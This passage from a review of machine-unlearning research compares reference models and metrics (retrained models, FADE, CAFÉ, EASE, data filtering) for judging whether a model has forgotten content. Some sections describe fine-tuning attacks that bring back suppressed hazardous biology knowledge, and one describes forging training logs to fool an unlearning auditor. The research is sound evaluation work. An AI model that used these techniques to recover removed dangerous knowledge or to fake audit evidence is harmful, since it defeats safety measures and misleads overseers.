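| Other text in place of every mention | A guess that depends on the new text | Separating the effect of the subject from the effect of having less data |

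Removing only the novels should greatly reduce the model's ability to recite them, but it would still know most of the plot, because reviews, encyclopedias and fan pages retell it. Li, Wang and colleagues used a retrained model with a benchmark built from the novels, and the model still knew some facts from them. Such a model meets the classic definition of unlearning, or untraining, but would not satisfy a developer who wanted the subject gone.

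Removing every mention of Harry Potter requires a rule for what counts as a mention. A search for his name would miss an article about Hogwarts that never uses it. Deleting every document that mentions him would also remove unrelated facts about King's Cross station or the actor Daniel Radcliffe. If the developer deleted only the sentences that mention him, the model might still learn that Radcliffe became famous as a child, but not why.

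In a world without the novels, Radcliffe might not be famous, and another character might be the usual example of a boy wizard. Nobody can collect text from that world. A language model could generate some, but the result would depend on the model's predictions of how publishing and film would have developed without the novels.

Replacing the removed novels with other text keeps the amount of training text constant, which helps a researcher who wants to know what the novels contributed beyond their length. But the choice of replacement can affect how the model handles the unfamiliar name "Harry Potter". A model trained on extra children's fantasy might complete a sentence about him as if he were a character in a story, while one trained on extra news reports might complete it as if he were a politician.

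The four models would give the same answers to many questions, such as what the capital of France is. Consistency only requires that the versions have the same effect on the outcome in question, so "the model without Harry Potter" is well defined for those questions. It is poorly defined for questions about Rowling, Radcliffe or boy wizards, where a tester is most likely to look for signs of incomplete forgetting. A developer can resolve this by stating which text would have been missing and what, if anything, would have replaced it.

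### One dataset, many models

Even after a developer settles the data, retraining can produce many models, because training involves random choices determined by a number called a seed. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) studied how much the seed matters in *On the Limitation of Evaluating Machine Unlearning*. Researchers usually train one model and run an unlearning method on it several times, with a different unlearning seed each time. They run a deterministic method only once, because it gives the same result every time.

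Lanyon and colleagues compared this practice with training eleven models and unlearning from each. They used the image classifier ResNet-18 and three versions of CIFAR, and measured accuracy on the forget and retain sets. Two deterministic methods, SSD and LFSSD, were the most sensitive to the training seed, but their results would have appeared not to vary under the usual practice.

The explanation follows from a standard formula. If $Z$ is the measured accuracy and $S$ is the training seed, then

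$$\mathrm{Var}(Z)=\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Z\mid S]\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Z\mid S)\big]$$

The first term is the variation between trained models, and the second is the average variation between unlearning runs on the same model. An experiment with one training seed can't measure the first term and estimates the second from only one model, so its estimate of the total can be too low or too high. Suppose two seeds are equally likely. After unlearning, the average accuracy on the forget set is 18 percent with the first seed and 22 percent with the second, and the variances between runs are 1 and 49. The total variance is $4+25=29$, but a researcher who used only one seed would estimate about 1 with the first or 49 with the second.

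Lanyon and colleagues acknowledge that, for each dataset and model, they compared only one example of the usual practice with one example of their alternative. Their finding still affects any comparison with a single retrained model. If an unlearned model differs from one retrained model, the tester needs several more retrained models to tell whether the difference is larger than the ordinary variation among them.

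In Pearl's three steps, the seed is a background condition, so a developer who recorded it could keep it fixed and retrain without the forget set. This may not identify a single model that would have existed, because training uses examples in small batches, and removing an example leaves its batch one short. The developer can leave that batch smaller or fill the gap from the next one, which changes every later batch. The two choices may produce different models, and neither is clearly the better counterfactual. Comparing distributions over seeds, as the formal definition does, avoids having to choose a single model.

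### The same weights from different data

Different training data can also lead to the same model. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, use this to argue that nobody can prove unlearning from a model's weights. Each training step changes the weights $w$ by an average over a batch of $b$ examples:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\nabla\ell(w_t,x_i)$$

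Here $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient of the loss on one example and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The update depends only on the average gradient, so another batch with the same average has the same effect. In a made-up model with a single weight, four examples with gradients of 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 average 0.3, and so do four others with 0.4, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. If someone asks the company to delete the first example, it can replace the first batch with the second in its records without changing the weights.

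A dishonest company could do this for every step that used the deleted example. It would search the remaining data for batches with nearly the same average gradient and write a training log that lists them instead. An auditor who repeated the steps would get almost the same weights, which would be close enough because auditors already allow for small differences between computers. Thudi and colleagues call two datasets forgeable if such substitutions work, and they demonstrate this on standard models and datasets. The company could then claim to have unlearned the example without changing the model.

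Training has been compared to building a castle with Lego bricks borrowed from friends. Suppose two friends lent identical bricks, and one of them wants theirs back. The builder could return an unused brick from the other friend and leave the castle standing. This is acceptable if the friend only wants a brick back, but not if they want nothing of theirs in the castle.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the algorithm. A company can show that it ran a suitable procedure, perhaps with cryptographic proofs of the computation, but it can't use the finished weights as evidence. Their argument refutes the definition of an unlearned model as any model that training on the retain set could have produced. The same objection applies to Cao and Yang's early test, which required a match with only one possible retrained system.

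The distributional definition still holds, because it concerns what training on the retain set *would* produce and how often. Ordinary training chooses batches at random and might almost never choose the forged sequence. Thudi and colleagues write that their result invalidates all existing approximate methods, but this is too strong for methods with a proof about the algorithm, such as that of Guo and colleagues. Tests of behaviour also remain useful for assessing danger, since a model that explains how to make a nerve agent is equally dangerous whichever documents appear in its training log.

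### Knowledge as a confounder

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, use a causal model to choose a reference directly. They start from a graph with three variables: the text so far, $X$; the next word, $Y$; and the facts about the person to be forgotten, $E$. Arrows run from $E$ to both $X$ and $Y$, and from $X$ to $Y$. The facts are a confounder, which means they are a common cause of $X$ and $Y$. For the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, they explain both why a text says "born in 1819 in the town of" and why the next word is "Rantzau".

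Liu and colleagues imagine parallel universes in which Wattenbach was someone else, perhaps a man born in New York in 1923. They want the connection between $X$ and $Y$ that remains when the facts no longer influence the text, and calculate it with a standard formula:

$$P(Y\mid do(X=x))=\sum_e P(Y\mid X=x,\,E=e)\,P(E=e)$$

Ordinary prediction would weight each universe by how well it fits the text, and a mention of 1819 would be evidence for the real one. Intervening on the text removes this evidence, so each universe keeps its prior weight.

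The original model has learned only from the real universe, so the method uses facts about other people in place of Wattenbach's. It replaces his name with another person's, instructs the model to use facts about that person, and changes the name back in the output. It averages the results over 20 people and trains the model to match the average. *Who's Harry Potter?*, which trains a model to treat a famous name like a generic one, is the special case with a single replacement.

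The earlier made-up example of the French author shows what averaging does. Suppose a fifth of the replacement authors write in French, and the model gives "French" a probability of 0.94 for them and 0.02 for the rest. The average is $0.2\times0.94+0.8\times0.02\approx0.20$, the same as in the retrained model. With a single replacement, the target would be either 0.94 or 0.02. The average also depends on the choice of replacements, and would be much higher if they all had French names. That choice is the extra assumption that Pearl says an open-ended instruction needs.

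Liu and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B, using 100 real but little-known people and their Wikipedia pages. After unlearning, the model responded to over 90 percent of questions about them by indicating that the information was unavailable, although the training included no refusals. They explain that averaging makes each specific answer less likely, until replies such as "I don't know" become more likely than any of them. In 30 runs for each number of names, using more names made such replies more common and the results more stable.

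On TOFU, however, the version with one replacement name came closer to the retrained model. The retrained model assigns fairly high probability to its guesses, while averaging over several names spreads the probability more evenly. The causal target and the retrained model are therefore different references, even though both represent a model without the facts.

The method assumes that everything else in the world stays the same when the person's facts change. This is plausible for Wattenbach, since Rantzau would still be in Holstein if the facts about him changed. The researchers left out celebrities because facts about them are tied to too many other things. Harry Potter has the same problem, because a universe in which he was an accountant would also need a different Rowling and a different Radcliffe.

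### Influence that survives retraining

In tabular data, a removed feature can still affect predictions through other columns. Mazhar and Galhotra (2026), in *CAFÉ*, give the example of a bank that is no longer allowed to use applicants' locations to predict whether they will repay a loan. Even after the model is retrained without the location column, a move still affects the prediction because it changes the applicant's commute distance, which is another column. If a move lengthens the commute by 30 kilometres and the model adds 0.2 percentage points of risk per kilometre, the predicted risk of default rises by 6 percentage points.

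CAFÉ is a test for this kind of influence, and it needs only the model's predictions and a graph that the tester supplies. It takes a real case $x$ and creates two versions, $x_0$ and $x_1$, with different values of the removed feature. It then recalculates everything downstream of that feature, following Pearl's three steps. If an applicant's commute is 5 kilometres longer than their location would suggest, the extra 5 kilometres are a background condition and stay in both versions. The remaining influence is the average size of the change in the prediction:

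$$I(M)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\big|M(x_1)-M(x_0)\big|$$

where $T$ is the set of test cases and $M$ is the model. This is the total effect. Changing only the feature and freezing the other columns gives the direct effect, and recalculating only the columns along one path shows how much influence that path carries.

Mazhar and Galhotra tested CAFÉ on two artificial networks with known causes, Insurance and ALARM. For each network, they used 60 models from four unlearning methods, all still influenced to some degree by the feature, and 15 control models trained without the feature or anything downstream of it. The table gives percentages for Insurance and then ALARM.

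| Test | Found influence after retraining without the column | Found influence in all 60 models | False alarms on controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing only the feature itself | 0 / 0 | 75 / 75 | 0 / 0 |
| Inferring the feature from predictions | 13 / 7 | 27 / 12 | 33 / 13 |
| CAFÉ | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 |

Retraining without the column left 84 percent of the feature's influence on the Insurance dataset and 93 percent on the ALARM dataset. On real census data, CAFÉ estimated that 94 percent of the influence of sex on predicted income remained after retraining, mainly through a column that records "husband" or "wife". Tests that changed only the removed feature detected no influence, because the model no longer used it as an input.

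A model retrained without the location column fully meets a request to stop using that column, so these results don't show that retraining failed at that task. The model does not, however, meet a policy that predictions must not change when someone moves. Similarly, removing the Harry Potter novels is different from removing everything that followed from them.

CAFÉ's verdict depends on the graph. When the researchers added a false arrow from the feature to a column that the control models used, CAFÉ raised false alarms on 93 percent of the Insurance controls and 80 percent of the ALARM controls. The census figure can't be checked against a known true value, and it relies on a rough ordering of the columns that puts family status after sex. Mazhar and Galhotra say extending the method to language models is an open problem, because someone would have to specify which other content should change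 when an edit removes a person from a text.

### Causal routing

*Causal Routing for Unlearning* (Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) uses "causal" in a looser sense. Its method, CRU, leaves the original model's weights unchanged and adds small networks called routers, so any change in behaviour must come from the routers. CRU has no causal graph of the world or the training data.

CRU first runs the forget set through the model and finds the neurons in the last four layers whose average activations vary most between examples. A router in each layer then multiplies each of these activations by a gate between 0 and 1. If $g_F$ and $g_R$ are a layer's average gate values on the forget and retain sets, training minimises the average over layers of

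$$g_F+\lambda\,(g_R-1)^2$$

This closes the gates on forgotten material and keeps them open elsewhere. On the larger TOFU task, average gate values ranged from 0.01 to 0.06 on the forget set and from 0.79 to 0.85 on the retain set. A router that couldn't distinguish the two sets would have settled at 0.5 for both.

TOFU's statistical test did not distinguish CRU from the retain model. With Llama on the larger task, CRU kept a usefulness score of 0.53, while NPO's fell to zero. In a test about 20 real people with the small model Phi-3-mini, CRU reduced word overlap with the true answers to 0.052 on adversarial questions, against 0.250 for the next best method. CRU also lowered general knowledge scores somewhat and made the model slightly more vulnerable to membership inference attacks.

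The choice of neurons matters, because gating the same number of random ones left the model close to its original behaviour. But between 27 and 59 percent of the selected neurons, depending on the model, are not specific to the forgotten concept, since they would also have been selected using the retain set. The training loss depends only on average gate values, so two routers that suppress different neurons can score equally well.

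The knowledge is still in the unchanged weights, and anyone who can remove the routers gets the original model back, although Prenkaj and colleagues take the low adversarial score to mean that "the knowledge is gone". CRU specifies its intervention precisely, but uses an activation close to zero as its reference for absence. Later layers may respond to zeros in ways unrelated to a lack of knowledge, so closing the gates doesn't necessarily reproduce any of the four models that never learned about Harry Potter.

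## How close each reference comes to a model that never learned the concept

Once a developer has decided which text would have been missing from training, the standard for judging each reference is a model retrained without that text. Cong and colleagues use this standard to criticise most current references. They treat refusals, uniform outputs and the suppression of old answers as surrogate targets, which researchers use because they don't know the retrained model's answer distribution.

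A surrogate is most likely to be wrong when the retain set also partly supports the answer to be forgotten. In the made-up example of the French author, the original model gives "French" a probability of 0.94, mostly because of the forget set. A model trained only on text about other authors still gives it 0.20. A developer who bans the answer removes that 0.20 as well.

Cong and colleagues derive a lower bound on the resulting error. Let $A$ be the set of answers that a method suppresses, $\rho$ the probability that the retrained model gives to $A$, and $\alpha$ the most that the unlearned model may still give to it. If $\alpha<\rho$, then

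$$\mathrm{TV}(p_R,\,p_\theta)\;\ge\;\rho-\alpha$$

where $p_R$ is the retrained model's distribution, $p_\theta$ the unlearned model's, and $\mathrm{TV}$ the total variation distance. The proof is short. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of answers, and $A$ is one such set.

The bound also covers refusals, because a method that makes the model always refuse suppresses every other answer. The table gives each candidate's distance from the retrained model in the example.

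| | English | French | Spanish | German | "I don't know" | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Uniform output | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| "French" set to zero, rest rescaled | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Original model | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Always refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |

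The refusal is further from the retrained model than the original model is, even though the original has forgotten nothing. By the bound, setting "French" to zero adds at least 0.20 to the refusal's distance. The other 0.17 arises because the original model's remaining probabilities are equal for English and Spanish, while the retrained model gives English a much higher probability. The uniform output comes close to the retrained model only because the example allows five answers, all of them sensible. Spread over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it would be almost as far away as possible.

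Suppressing fewer answers preserves more retained knowledge but lets more paraphrases through, as happened with NPO. Cong and colleagues call this the suppression-scope dilemma.

### Subtracting the forget set's contribution

Cong and colleagues propose estimating how much the forget set changed the probability of each answer, and then undoing that change. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the change is

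$$\Delta(y,x)=\log p_0(y\mid x)-\log p_R(y\mid x)$$

In the example, $\Delta$ is about 1.5 for French, −3.2 for English and −2.0 for Spanish. Subtracting these values from the original model's log probabilities gives exactly the retrained model's. But computing them requires the retrained model.

Their method, EASE, estimates the change with two small assistant models, both made from a shortened copy of the original. It first finds the retained examples that are most similar to the forget set. The deletion assistant learns the forget set together with these neighbours, and the compensation assistant learns only the neighbours. Each also learns to give equal probabilities on the data it isn't meant to represent. When the model writes an answer, EASE corrects its logits at every token:

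$$z_{\text{EASE}}=z_0-\beta^-z^-+\beta^+z^+$$

Here $z^-$ and $z^+$ are the assistants' logits, and the two constants $\beta$ set the strength of each correction. If a similar retained author also writes in French, the deletion assistant lowers the logit for "French" for both authors, and the compensation assistant restores it for the retained one. Using 40 random retained examples instead of the 40 nearest neighbours reduced the overall score on one TOFU task from 0.59 to 0.34, mainly because the model lost retained knowledge.

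On TOFU, EASE had the best overall score in five of six main settings. With Llama-2-7B and 1 percent of the authors to forget, it scored 0.67 and the retrained model scored 0.64, so the overall score doesn't measure closeness to the retrained model. Cong and colleagues also compared the distributions of truth ratios directly, using the KL divergence from the retrained model. The divergence was 0.016 for EASE, 0.050 for ULD, an earlier method that also corrects logits, and 0.268 for SimNPO, a variant of NPO that doesn't need the original model during training. The margins of error for EASE and ULD overlap, so only the advantage over SimNPO is clear.

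To test mixed evidence, they wrote 232 questions that each ask about one forgotten author and one retained author. Word overlap with the forgotten answers was 0.374 for the original model, 0.282 for the retrained model, 0.315 for ULD and 0.245 for EASE. They count EASE's lower figure as an improvement, but ULD's figure was slightly closer to the retrained model's.

A similar problem affects their results on MUSE, a benchmark that uses six criteria to test the removal of whole collections of books or news articles. Cong and colleagues report four of the six. Verbatim memorization measures how much of the removed text the model reproduces, and knowledge memorization measures how well it answers questions about the content. Privacy leakage is measured with a membership inference attack, on a scale where the retrained model is at zero. Utility is performance on retained material. These are the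 results for news.

| Model | Verbatim memorization | Knowledge memorization | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.9 | 64.4 | −98.7 | 55.5 |
| Retrained | 20.2 | 31.7 | 0.0 | 56.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.1 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 29.1 | 32.9 | 108.9 | 46.5 |
| RMU | 38.6 | 50.9 | 97.7 | 49.6 |
| EASE | 13.1 | 32.3 | 31.1 | 49.9 |

EASE comes very close to the retrained model on knowledge but reproduces less of the articles' text. The researchers treat lower verbatim memorization as better, which conflicts with their definition of the goal. A model that never saw the articles still scores 20 on verbatim memorization, presumably because news stories share names, phrases and events.

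### One reference answer or the whole distribution

TOFU's forget-quality score compares a model with the retrained one only through the truth ratio, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test statistic is the largest difference, over all values of $r$, between the two models' shares of forget questions with a truth ratio below $r$. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Some papers report the p-value's base-10 logarithm, so that 0 is the best score and the usual threshold of 0.05 becomes −1.3.

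Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, show that the score depends heavily on the wording of the true answer. After gradient ascent on 1 percent of the authors, the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved from −20.73 to −5.03, but in the examples they print, the model still gave the original answers word for word. When they put the original wording into the ratio in place of TOFU's reworded answer, the score was −31.05. TOFU would still have failed this model at −5.03, but a researcher comparing methods would have seen a large improvement where little forgetting had occurred.

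Their alternative, FADE, samples answers from both models and checks how likely each model finds the other's:

$$\mathrm{FADE}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_R}\left[\log\frac{p_R(y\mid x)}{p_\theta(y\mid x)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The first term is large if the unlearned model never gives answers that the retrained model would give, and the second is large if it gives answers that the retrained model never would. Cho and colleagues also computed FADE between models retrained with different seeds to see how much difference to expect from chance.

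None of the five methods tested on TOFU came down to that level. NPO and DPO levelled off well above it, and two methods based on gradient ascent moved further from the retrained model as training went on. For example, when asked about the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, three retrained models gave "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" probabilities of about 15, 41 and 18 percent. After refusal training with DPO, the probability of that answer was about one in a billion, and after NPO it was about one in ten trillion.

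FADE has no upper limit and is very sensitive to tiny probabilities. In the example of the French author, it is 3.2 for the original model, 0.6 for the uniform output and 7.2 for a model that refuses 95 percent of the time. It is infinite for the model with "French" set to exactly zero, although that model is closer to the retrained one than the original is by total variation distance. A high FADE score therefore shows that a model gives little or no probability to answers that a model ignorant of the concept would sometimes give, but users might rarely notice the difference.

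For images, Cho and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on pictures in 50 artistic styles and trained comparison models without Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh. They then measured the distance from the comparison models. EDiff and SHS are two other unlearning methods.

| Model | Monet | Picasso | Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison model with another seed | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Original | 84.4 | 86.0 | 108.2 |
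| SHS | 171.6 | 186.2 | 149.2 |
| ESD | 180.9 | 176.3 | 209.4 |
| SalUn | 214.6 | 213.3 | 216.9 |
| EDiff | 334.7 | 341.5 | 327.8 |

All four methods ended further from the comparison models than the original model was. ESD and EDiff had still passed the benchmark's usual test, in which a classifier looks for the forgotten style, in 98 to 100 percent of pictures. When asked for a Van Gogh, the comparison models drew in a consistent but wrong style, with browns, blues and wavy backgrounds, while ESD and EDiff drew pictures with no particular style. This is evidence against using the unconditional output to represent what a model that never learned a style would draw. It isn't conclusive, because Stable Diffusion had probably seen Van Gogh's paintings before the fine-tuning, and because the researchers had to approximate the probability of an image from the model's denoising errors.

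### Comparing with many retrained models

The organisers of a 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, based their evaluation directly on the formal definition of unlearning. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes the task, which attracted 1,121 teams. A model had learned to predict people's ages from photographs, and some of those people wanted their data removed. Entries had to run in about a fifth of the time retraining would take.

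The organisers compared 512 unlearned models with 512 retrained ones. For each forgotten photograph, they recorded how confident every model was in the correct answer, then looked for the threshold, or pair of thresholds, that best separated the two groups. The error rates of this rule give an estimate of $\varepsilon$:

$$\hat\varepsilon=\max\left\{\log\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{FNR}},\ \log\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FNR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}\right\}$$

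The false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) measure how often the rule puts a model in the wrong group, one for each kind of mistake. If FPR is 0.10, FNR is 0.20 and $\delta$ is negligible, the estimate is $\log(0.80/0.10)$, or about 2.1. Each increase of 0.5 in the estimate halves the points a method earns for that photograph. The final score is the average points per photograph multiplied by the model's accuracy on retained photographs and its accuracy on new ones, each divided by a retrained model's accuracy on the same photographs.

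Several leading entries scored better than established methods such as SCRUB and SalUn. The entry that was best at forgetting removed 99 percent of the weights before repairing the model, and its score was reduced the most for lost accuracy. Many papers report only the difference in average accuracy on the forget set, but methods with similar differences often had very different scores here. The retrained model correctly classified 85.6 percent of the photographs in the forget set.

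To save computation, the competition started all 512 unlearning runs from a single original model. When the organisers later used more original models, they found that starting from one had underestimated a leading method that adds no random noise, which is the seed problem Lanyon and colleagues describe. The ranking was otherwise stable. The evaluation also measures only confidence in the correct answer, so it can't detect whether a model spreads its wrong guesses as a retrained model would. The organisers acknowledge that if every use of an unlearning method needed such a test, retraining would take less computation.

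Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, tested 12 measures of unlearning. They trained 30 small Llama models on facts about the TOFU authors chosen for forgetting, presented in various formats, and 30 on similar data without those facts. They then checked how often each measure ranked a model with the knowledge above one without it. The truth ratio did so 95 percent of the time, simple word overlap 79 percent and the probability of a reworded answer 71 percent. The truth ratio did less well when they tested whether its results held up under further training on the forget set. The best measure overall was extraction strength, which reflects how little of the true answer a model needs to see before it can complete the rest.

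They also compared unlearning methods with a retrained model. In the table, a higher forgetting score means less knowledge of the forget set, and the privacy score falls as a model becomes easier to tell apart from the retrained one.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
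| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 |

Most of these methods forget more than the retrained model, and those that forget the most have the worst privacy scores. AltPO had passed TOFU's comparison in its developers' tests. Dorna and colleagues tuned every method without access to a retrained model, as a real developer would have to, which may explain part of the difference. They also found that combining the scores in another way changed the ranking considerably. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) has the same problem with a simpler distance, which adds the gap in accuracy on the forget set to the gap on the retain set. The paper acknowledges that weighting the two equally is a choice.

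The results of all these tests depend on which questions the tester asks. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) generated text that differs from the forget set in content and wording, but that a model predicts better after training on the forget set. After unlearning with NPO or RMU, they applied seven common measures to both the forget set and the generated text. The two results differed substantially in 61.1 percent of cases, usually because the generated text appeared less forgotten. However, they had no model retrained without the forget set for comparison, and such a model might also do well on the generated text.

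### Matching outputs and matching activations

*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) proves that an unlearned model can give the same outputs as a retrained one and still have different internal activations. For example, if one neuron's activation is ten times larger than in the retrained model and the weight applied to it is ten times smaller, the outputs are identical. A difference in activations therefore isn't in itself evidence of leftover knowledge.

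They trained ten image classifiers on CIFAR-10 without one class, plus an eleventh as a check, and compared activations using centred kernel alignment (CKA):

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^\top,\,YY^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|\,\|YY^\top\|}$$

Each row of $X$ holds one model's activations for a picture, and the same row of $Y$ holds the other model's activations for that picture. $XX^\top$ contains the similarity between the first model's activations for every pair of pictures, and $YY^\top$ contains these similarities for the second model. CKA is 1 when the two matrices are equal up to a constant factor.

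On pictures of the forgotten class, the eleventh retrained model had an average CKA of 0.80 with the other ten, and the original model averaged 0.58. The model produced with SCRUB never predicted the forgotten class, but it averaged 0.52, so its activations were less similar to the retrained models' than the original model's were. Every unlearning method scored outside the normal range for retrained models on these pictures.

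Yong and colleagues tested whether the difference matters in practice by training the models further on five pictures of the forgotten class. They counted how many passes over these pictures each model needed to recognise 90 percent of new pictures from that class.

| Model | CKA on the forgotten class | Passes needed | Accuracy on other classes by then (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.80 | 44–48 (7 of 10 models) | 36–58 |
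| POUR-D | 0.63 | 15–16 (2 of 3 runs) | 77–78 |
| SSD | 0.60 | 25–35 | 79–83 |
| SCRUB | 0.52 | 4–5 | 0 |
| Amnesiac | 0.09 | Never recovered | – |

SSD and POUR-D relearned the class faster than the retrained models and kept more of their other abilities, which suggests that they had retained something useful. SCRUB's recovery is weak evidence of retention, because the model recognised nothing else and may have been giving the same answer to every picture. The Amnesiac model's activations were the least like a retrained model's, yet it did not relearn the class in the time allowed. Having activations like a retrained model's and resisting relearning are therefore separate properties that have to be measured separately.

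### Relearning as a test of what remains

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tests more cleanly whether matching outputs is enough. The researchers trained one language model on all the data and another, the oracle, with ordinary web text in place of the forget set. They then trained the first model to imitate the oracle until their outputs were almost the same. When they fine-tuned both on the forget set, the imitator learned it significantly faster. Its weights had contained the knowledge before the imitation training, which evidently did not remove all of it.

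Fine-tuning on harmless data can bring forgotten knowledge back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes unlearned models that recover forgotten content after fine-tuning on material that doesn't include it. Ideally, this wouldn't happen to a model retrained without that content. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) reports a similar result for its own method, which tries to make a model forget everything except a chosen field. After the model was fine-tuned on 400 ordinary instructions, about 40 percent of attempts to get harmful answers from it succeeded. The paper recommends the method only for models that nobody will fine-tune afterwards.

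### Models that never read the text

For large language models, the closest thing to a true reference is a model trained from the start on data with the subject filtered out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. Their stricter filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list drawn from WMDP's hazardous biology papers, about 8 percent of the main training documents. Filtering didn't reduce performance on unrelated subjects. The filter also removed harmless documents and probably missed some hazardous ones, so the result only approximates a model trained on nothing about the subject.

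Results from these models show that 25 percent is a doubtful standard for ignorance on WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of the biology questions right, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the filtered models still scored somewhat higher than models treated with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to make its activations on hazardous text perpendicular to the original ones. When the models judged each answer separately, the filtered ones performed at chance. A very low multiple-choice score can therefore mean that a method has made a model score lower than one trained on very little of the material.

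The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text, over ten times as much as models treated after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't bring out hazardous knowledge in the filtered models.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge, as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They filtered whole documents or individual tokens from the training data, and compared this with applying RMU, an unlearning method, to an ordinary model. The RMU model was at first worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, but it needed less training on medical text to catch up with an untreated model. Models trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many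 tokens as the RMU model, and those trained with the strictest token filtering needed 13 times as many.

Their models also give rare evidence of how a model answers when it lacks a whole field. They scored around chance on medical exams. Some replies to medical questions repeated the same word, and others had little to do with the question. One was fluent but wrong, explaining that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer. None of these replies looks much like a uniform output or a polite "I don't know", though larger models might guess more sensibly.

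The filtered models' activations still distinguished medical words from others almost as well as an ordinary model's, but were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. So a model can learn very little about a subject and still have activations that indicate whether a text is about it. Requiring a model's internal state to contain no information about the subject would be a stricter standard than the filtered models meet.

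A model can also resist relearning a concept more than a model that never learned it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data and, after every 50 training steps, took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. The table shows results for models with about a billion parameters. The middle column gives the increase in loss on the correct answers to medical questions, compared with an unfiltered model. The last column gives the amount of medical text each model had to train on to predict such text as well as the unfiltered model.

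| Training | Added medical loss at first | Tokens needed (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents filtered | 1.27 | 0.10 |
| Tokens filtered | 3.04 | 0.23 |
| Documents filtered, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 |
| Documents filtered, with suppression during training | 4.09 | 2.09 |

RMU made the model look the most ignorant, but added little to the fine-tuning needed to recover the knowledge. Suppression during training made recovery take 20 times as much fine-tuning. The resulting model is further from one that never studied medicine, because it is unusually bad at learning the subject. This may help a developer who publishes a model's weights, but it shows that slower relearning doesn't always mean a closer match to ignorance. The small token counts aren't comparable with the 305 million in O'Brien and colleagues' test, because learning to predict medical prose is much easier than learning to answer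 expert questions.

*Pristine Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison for image generators. It isolates restricted concepts during the original training and compares the result with methods that edit a finished model. In a test on dog breeds, the classifier recognised no restricted breeds in the generator's images, and the generator drew permitted breeds more accurately than UCE, the best of the editing methods. According to the paper, editing will still be necessary for restrictions that developers think of later.

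### When distance from the retrained model matters

Supporters of refusal and suppression can accept these measurements but deny that they count against their methods. A total variation distance of 0.95 is a failure if the aim is to remove the influence of the forget set, but the retrained model is the wrong standard if the aim is to stop a chatbot from giving out an address. For that purpose, the retrained model's 20 percent chance of guessing "French" in the example would be a fault. Yoon and colleagues likewise ask for a comparison with retraining only when someone claims to have removed the data's influence.

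O'Brien and colleagues found a case in which suppressing knowledge protects better than never teaching it. They gave models hazardous biology questions along with a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well because they could read and use the passage. Circuit breaking made models much worse at this task, so it offers some protection when a model can search the web. A model retrained without the hazardous papers would presumably behave like the filtered ones.

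This defence is much weaker once the weights are public, because anyone can then fine-tune the model to recover the knowledge that suppression left in place. O'Brien and colleagues also combined filtering with circuit breaking, which protected best against most of their attacks. But no model they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it on hazardous text and supplied the relevant passage.

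A model can also refuse questions about a subject it really doesn't know. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The models trained on text with the medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model with the same refusal training, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The models trained on text with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.
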